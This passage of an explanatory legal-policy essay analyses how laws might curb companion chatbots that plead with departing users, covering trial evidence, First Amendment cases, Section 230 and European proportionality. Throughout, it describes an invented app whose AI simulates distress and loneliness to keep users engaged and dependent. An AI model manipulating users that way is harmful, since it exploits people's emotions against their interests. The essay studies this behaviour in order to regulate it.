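Under a list of presumed violations, an enforcer would win by proving that the app pleads with users not to leave, unless the company showed that the plea does not substantially raise dependence. The company, which can switch the plea off, would then have to pay for the experiment. But an app with 5,000 users could not put 3,800 in each group, so for small companies the presumption would amount to a ban. CCIA objects that Washington's list of manipulative techniques gives only examples, leaving developers unsure what else is forbidden. A closed list would answer that objection, and companies would also know exactly which tactics remain available.

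A safe harbour protects a company that has taken specified precautions. The Reason Foundation proposed one for operators that disclose that the chatbot is AI, stop it from claiming to be human and have a crisis protocol. None of these precautions shows whether a product makes people dependent. The proposal sensibly gave no protection to operators that broke the restrictions on manipulative techniques.

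A safe harbour for emotional tactics should require a large trial. With 400 people per group, a trial would have about a 15% chance of detecting the difference between 3% and 2%. If the company passed whenever the result was not statistically significant, the harmful plea would pass about 85% of the time. The law should instead require the company to show that any rise is below a stated limit, so that a trial too small to be informative fails. The protection should also lapse when the company substantially changes its model.

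A rule that targets **an effect joined to a means**, such as simulated distress that raises dependence, would catch none of the five harmless products in the earlier table. It would still cover the harmful tutor if the tutor's claims of loneliness made learners dependent. But it would miss harm that involves no trick, such as the shift away from human support that Shi and colleagues found with ordinary ChatGPT.

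Requirements to test and report have unusually broad support. Shi and colleagues want large platforms to publish independent audits of whether heavy emotional use is associated with loneliness and less human contact. EPIC wants operators to test their safeguards regularly. ITIF, which opposes many restrictions on AI companions, thinks it reasonable to involve licensed professionals in designing and testing mental health chatbots, as a Utah law does.

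Washington requires operators to publish how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year. This count can mislead, because a low figure could mean that users are well or that the chatbot fails to notice when they aren't. It would be more useful to compare rates of dependence between users randomly assigned to groups with and without a given feature.

The duty to test would also make the presumption fairer. A company could keep using its plea if a proper test found no meaningful rise in dependence, but it would have no evidence to defend the plea if it refused to test. A regulator could pool trials from small companies that use similar tactics, so that an app with 5,000 users would also have a way to rebut the presumption.

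## Whether a rule about emotional effect is a rule about speech

A rule that covers the right products can still be unconstitutional. The First Amendment to the United States Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech. A farewell plea consists of words, so the company behind the invented app would argue that a rule against the plea is censorship.

### Content-based and content-neutral laws

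American courts first ask whether a law restricts expression. If it does, they ask whether it is content-based, meaning it treats speech differently because of its subject or message. A ban on political songs is content-based, while a ban on all loud music after midnight is content-neutral.

A content-based law normally faces strict scrutiny. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary, and few laws pass this test. A content-neutral law faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires only that the law serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

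According to the ACLU's *First Amendment 101* (2026), "content-based" laws include those that target speech because of its function or purpose. A ban on replies "designed to" make users feel guilty might therefore count, even though it names no particular words. The Supreme Court limited this idea in 2022, when it held that Austin's special restrictions on signs advertising things located elsewhere were content-neutral, even though an inspector has to read a sign to apply them. A rule about what a chatbot may do after a user says goodbye could be neutral for a similar reason, since it depends on when the chatbot speaks.

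### When the harm is the listener's reaction

The main precedent against effect-based rules is the Supreme Court's *Boos v. Barry* (1988). Three people challenged a District of Columbia law that banned signs near an embassy if they tended to bring the foreign government into "public odium" or "public disrepute". Two of them wanted to hold signs such as "Release Sakharov" outside the Soviet embassy. The city argued that the law protected diplomats' dignity and wasn't an objection to any message.

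The city relied on an earlier case in which the Court had treated zoning for adult cinemas as content-neutral because it was aimed at "secondary effects", such as crime near the cinemas, that were unrelated to what the films showed. Justice O'Connor rejected the comparison, writing that the "emotive impact of speech on its audience" is not a secondary effect. That part of the opinion lacked a majority, but two more justices agreed that listeners' reactions are not secondary effects.

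O'Connor added that if a city had restricted adult films to prevent psychological damage to viewers, the restriction would have been content-based. A rule meant to prevent emotional dependence is similar enough that it might be content-based too.

In *Forsyth County v. Nationalist Movement* (1992), the Court applied the same reasoning to a permit fee. The Georgia county could charge more for a parade permit if it expected to need more police. The county said it only wanted to recover its costs, but the Court held that the fee was content-based because those costs depended on how people reacted to the marchers' message.

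The best experiment on the invented app replaces the plea with an equally friendly goodbye and changes nothing else. If dependence falls from 3% to 2%, as in the invented figures, the enforcer has shown that the harm comes from what the plea communicates. Under these cases, the company can then cite the same experiment as proof that the rule is about content.

*Boos* also gives the enforcer some support. The Court preferred a federal law against intimidating, coercing, threatening or harassing foreign officials, partly because it covered "any activity, including speech" that had those effects. A rule against any feature that substantially raises dependence, whether it is a plea, a reward for daily visits or a hidden delete button, looks more like that law than the ban on signs. But harassment is a much more familiar legal wrong than dependence, and the political signs in *Boos* had stronger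 protection than a companion's goodbye is likely to have.

### Violent video games and proof of harm

A content-based rule might survive strict scrutiny if the evidence for it were good enough. California's evidence was too weak in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down the state's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The state relied on psychological studies that linked such games to aggression. The Court objected that most of the studies showed correlation rather than causation, and that the effects were small and hard to distinguish from those of other media, including cartoons.

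Surveys linking heavy chatbot use to loneliness would fail for the same reason. Much of the survey evidence that helped New Mexico win against Meta might also fail if an appeal court decided that the case was really about speech. A large randomised trial of the invented app's plea would be far stronger evidence, because it could show causation and would measure a harm more serious than a briefly aggressive mood.

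Even then, the state would have to show that a less restrictive measure would not work. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down limits on sexually explicit cable channels partly because households could ask their cable company to block the channels. The hypothetical company would similarly offer a warning and an off switch. The state's best answer would be evidence that dependent users rarely use the switch.

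### Calling the plea conduct

An enforcer might avoid strict scrutiny by arguing that the plea is a design feature, and that designing a product is conduct rather than speech. The Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) makes this harder. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor in Colorado, challenged the state's ban on trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. She uses only conversation, which Colorado argued was a form of treatment and therefore conduct.

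The Court held, by eight votes to one, that Colorado was regulating speech and that calling the speech treatment made no difference. It also found that the law discriminated by viewpoint, because it allowed counsellors to support a client's identity but not to help change it. The Court sent the case back for more rigorous scrutiny. It left the ban on physical techniques in place because Chiles had not challenged it.

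The Court described two situations in which a law about conduct can restrict speech without facing strict scrutiny:

- **The speech is closely tied to separate unlawful conduct.** An example is promoting the sale of contraband.
- **The reason for the restriction has nothing to do with the message.** A ban on outdoor fires can apply to someone who burns a flag in protest.

The invented plea fits neither description well. Keeping someone in a conversation is not otherwise illegal, and the enforcer objects to the plea because of what it communicates. Unfairness law mostly covers conduct, but the Court held that such a law is still subject to demanding review when the government applies it to speech alone. The FTC could therefore face a First Amendment defence even though its unfairness test mentions no particular speech.

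The argument about conduct applies better to features such as a hidden delete button or a difficult cancellation process, which can keep users from leaving regardless of what the companion says.

*Chiles* is less damaging to a rule against pleas than it may first appear. Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, wrote separately that a content-based law which did not favour one viewpoint would raise a "different and more difficult question". She suggested that courts can be less strict when there is no realistic danger that the government is suppressing ideas. A state that stopped software from begging people to stay would not obviously be suppressing any idea. But only two justices signed that opinion, and Kagan was writing about health care.

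The majority also distinguished Colorado's ban from malpractice law, which requires a patient to prove an injury. The Court observed that exacting proof requirements can leave "breathing room" for speech, whereas Colorado could punish a counsellor without showing that any client had been hurt. An effect-based rule that requires proof of injury shares this advantage with malpractice law, so measuring the effect on users may strengthen the rule under *Chiles* even though it weakens the rule under *Boos*.

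### Commercial speech and minors

States have more freedom to regulate commercial speech than other speech. Courts normally apply a form of intermediate scrutiny to speech that proposes a sale, and they do not protect misleading advertising. "Subscribe tonight and I'll stay with you" proposes a sale, but "Please don't leave, I need you" does not, even if the company makes money when the user stays.

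The plea is false, but that alone doesn't remove its protection. The Supreme Court noted in *Chiles* that it had refused to turn the exception for fraud into a general exception for false statements. A user who knows that the companion is software and pays nothing has probably not been defrauded. An enforcer would do better to start with pleas attached to a purchase or a cancellation.

Restrictions that protect children are also easier to justify. The state has a compelling interest in their psychological wellbeing, and can argue that they are less able to resist a plea. But *Brown* was about minors, and the Court rejected the idea that a state may restrict whatever speech it considers bad for them. In 2025 the Court upheld age checks on pornography sites, but that case concerned material that is legally obscene for minors, which a companion's goodbye normally is not. Limiting a rule to minors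 therefore strengthens the state's case, but the rule would still need scrutiny.

### Whether anyone is speaking

A more radical argument is that a chatbot's reply is nobody's speech. Judge Anne Conway considered this in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a wrongful death case over the death of a 14-year-old who used Character.ai. The company argued that the First Amendment barred all the claims because users have a right to receive the chatbot's words. Conway allowed the company to assert its users' rights, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech.

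The company had compared its characters with those in video games, which the First Amendment protects. Conway thought the company had not explained why words that a language model strings together are expressive in the same way. Conway drew on Justice Barrett, who had asked in a 2024 case whether anyone makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves moderation decisions to AI. The same doubt arises if nobody at the invented company wrote or requested the plea.

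Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, replies that words strung together are speech by definition, and that a court can question only who the speaker is. The AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticises the ruling. These critics seem to have the better argument. If chatbot output had no protection, a government could forbid chatbots to criticise the president, and users would lose access to that criticism even if no human had written it.

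Conway's ruling was also provisional and did not bind other courts, and the families settled before any appeal court could review it. Enforcers can cite the ruling as a reason not to dismiss a case early, but it would be risky to base a law on it.

Conway let the product liability claims proceed where they arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expression within it. Goldman calls that distinction illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. The criticism is fair when the alleged defect is an emotional reply, but weaker when it is a missing age check. Goldman also quotes an Illinois court that rejected claims that the game platform Roblox was addictive and wrote that protections "do not disappear simply because expression is impactful".

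### California's Design Code and vague harms

A law can also fail because companies can't tell what it forbids. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022 prohibits a business from using dark patterns to lead children into actions that it knows, or has reason to know, are "materially detrimental" to a child's health or well-being. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, challenged the Act before it took effect.

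In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, kept the dark-pattern clause blocked because it was probably too vague. Judge Smith (2026), in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, wrote that the harms it covers could range from financial exploitation to "sleep loss, distraction, or hurt feelings". The clause also refers to a single child, so a company with millions of young users might be liable for one child's reaction. The maximum penalty is $7,500 per child for an intentional violation.

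California answered that the Act defines "dark pattern" and that companies need only act on what they already know. Smith was not persuaded, because a company can know that children lose sleep and still be unable to tell whether lost sleep counts under the Act.

The court did not hold that the clause violated freedom of speech. The trial judge had found that NetChoice was unlikely to win on that ground. *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity*, by the privacy group EPIC, argues that California could remove the vague words and keep the ban on manipulation. It adds that newer design codes in Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina do not use those words.

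The original effect-based rule for the invented app prohibits a "substantial rise in emotional dependence among its users". It avoids part of this problem because it concerns users as a group, but it would still need a named questionnaire, a cutoff score and a number in place of "substantial".

The Ninth Circuit also lifted the injunctions against the Act as a whole and against its age-estimation requirement. Because NetChoice had challenged both "on their face", it had to show that a substantial share of their possible applications were unconstitutional, and it had not produced enough evidence about how they would work. The case then returned to the trial court, according to Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026).

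### California's law on addictive feeds

California's Senate Bill 976 restricts personalised feeds for minors unless a parent consents. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Early Win Defending Law Protecting Children* (2025) announced a Ninth Circuit ruling that let most of the law take effect. JURIST's *US federal court upholds California social media youth protection law* (2025) reports that the court upheld a requirement that minors' accounts be private by default, finding that it satisfied intermediate scrutiny.

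The Ninth Circuit blocked a requirement to hide like and share counts by default, finding it content-based, according to Particle.news' *Ninth Circuit Largely Upholds California Law Curbing ‘Addictive’ Social Media Feeds*. The contrast with private accounts is useful for drafters, because a private account limits who can see a minor's posts, whatever they contain, while hiding like counts removes a particular piece of information. The Ninth Circuit's rulings do not bind New Mexico's courts, and the New Mexico judge later ordered Meta to hide like counts from minors.

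The trial judge found that the law's definition of "addictive feeds" was not content-based and that the record was too limited to settle NetChoice's challenge to the feed restrictions, according to Crowell's *NetChoice LLC v. Bonta*. The Ninth Circuit left the restrictions in place and held that NetChoice could not sue on its members' behalf. Meta, Google and TikTok therefore filed their own cases in November 2025, according to the Daily Journal's *Social media giants relaunch fight against state's personalized feed ban* (2025).

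On August 5, 2026, Judge Davila, in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, refused to block the feed restrictions. He held that the ranking systems carry no expressive message of their own, according to PPC Land's *Meta and TikTok lose as judge finds minors feeds are not protected*. MLex quotes him comparing the algorithms to "a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

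In *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights*, Calvert (2026) says the ruling harms platforms' rights and minors' ability to find lawful content efficiently. In *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*, Mackey (2026) raises a similar objection for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, on behalf of teenagers who want to receive recommended posts.

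MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026) reports that later in August, Davila refused to suspend enforcement during the companies' appeals. MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026) reported on September 14 that the companies had then asked the Ninth Circuit to intervene. The restrictions were therefore still enforceable when the speech question went to the appeals court.

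Even if Davila's reasoning survives, it will be hard to extend to a companion chatbot. A feed arranges existing posts, but a chatbot writes the plea itself, so a company would find it much easier to argue that the plea has a message.

No court appears to have ruled on a free speech challenge to a companion-chatbot law. California's law mostly requires disclosures and safety measures, and courts tend to review factual disclosures in commercial speech more leniently. Oregon's clause against attempts to "arouse guilt or sympathy in the user" looks more vulnerable because it defines the banned attempts by the reaction they seek. Washington's ban on "excessive praise" for minors could face a vagueness challenge.

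### Section 230 and text that a company's own model writes

Social media companies have a second defence. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. For instance, a person defamed in a Facebook post can sue the author, but generally not Facebook.

Judges in the social media cases have tried to separate the companies' designs from their users' posts. In 2023 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal lawsuits, let plaintiffs pursue claims about weak parental controls and accounts that were hard to delete. She held that Section 230 barred claims about endless feeds and recommendation algorithms, because fixing those alleged defects would change how the companies publish other people's posts. In the Los Angeles trial, the judge told jurors they could consider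 the apps' design but not content.

Gonzalez Rogers held that Section 230 did not cover notifications the companies wrote themselves, but that the First Amendment barred claims about their timing and frequency. A chatbot company could use that ruling to defend its plea, because the company wrote that text too.

Section 230 immunity fits a chatbot's replies poorly. It covers information from another "information content provider", which the law defines as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. When the company's model generates the plea, the company is at least partly responsible for it. Neither a user who designed a possessive character nor the people whose writing the model learned from chose the sentence that appeared when somebody said goodbye, though the company might argue that the reply came from them. Character Technologies relied on the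 First Amendment rather than Section 230 when it asked Conway to dismiss the Garcia case.

The two defences also conflict to some extent. To claim immunity under Section 230, a company must argue that the words came from someone else, but its speech claim is strongest if the words express its own message. In 2024 the Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that TikTok's recommendations were TikTok's own expression and therefore not covered by Section 230. Companies can reduce the conflict by relying on users' right to receive the words, as Character Technologies did.

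### Two versions of the invented app's rule

A legislature that wanted to stop the invented app's plea could write either of these rules:

| | Rule |
|---|---|
| **Likely to fail** | "A companion chatbot must not say anything likely to make a user feel guilty, sad or lonely about leaving." |
| **More likely to survive** | "When a user says that they are leaving, the companion must send nothing more until the user writes again, unless the user has asked for such messages or has said something suggesting that they are in danger." |

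The rule against guilt, sadness and loneliness depends directly on the listener's reaction, so a court would probably apply strict scrutiny under *Boos*. The rule is also vague, because a company can't know which goodbye will sadden one of its million users. And it doesn't let adults choose a melodramatic companion.

The exit rule applies equally to a plea, a joke and an advertisement. The user decides when the conversation stops and can choose to receive farewells. In *Rowan v. United States Post Office Department* (1970), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let householders make a company stop sending them mail, largely because the householder, not the government, made the decision. Unlike the recipient of unwanted mail, the user chose to install the app, but they have also said that they want to leave.

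The exception for danger depends on what the user has said. Once it applies, the companion may send any reply. If the exception covered only replies about safety, it would itself distinguish between messages by their content.

This neutrality means the rule also stops a harmless "Sleep well" unless the user has asked for farewells. The company would argue that the rule silences more speech than necessary. It would also point out that courts can treat a neutral-looking law as content-based if the government cannot justify it without referring to the content of the speech. Legislators who spent their hearings condemning guilt trips would make that argument easier. They should instead explain that people are entitled to end a conversation, and test how the effects of any reply from the companion compare with those of no reply.

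That test might produce only modest results. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people stayed an average of 16 seconds after a neutral farewell. The case for the exit rule would therefore depend more on respecting the user's decision than on preventing dependence.

The exit rule regulates design, so an enforcer has to prove only that the companion sent a message after the user said they were leaving. A legislature would still need a broader rule about effects to cover a companion that fosters dependence without trying to stop users from leaving. Preferably, that rule would require a measured injury and cover all kinds of features.

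### Proportionality in Europe

European courts protect expression under the European Convention on Human Rights and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. They ask whether a restriction has a clear legal basis, pursues a legitimate aim and is proportionate to that aim. They don't apply a separate test to content-based laws that such laws almost always fail. They usually give governments more freedom to restrict commercial expression than political speech.

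Proof that the plea harms users would therefore be a reason to uphold a rule rather than to apply a stricter test. A court would weigh how severe the harm is and how many people it affects against the loss of expression, and consider whether a warning would be enough. The rule against making users feel guilty, sad or lonely might still fail because it is too vague and broad. But a precise ban on simulated distress when users say goodbye would have a better chance in Europe than in the United States, especially if a good experiment had shown that the simulated distress makes people dependent.
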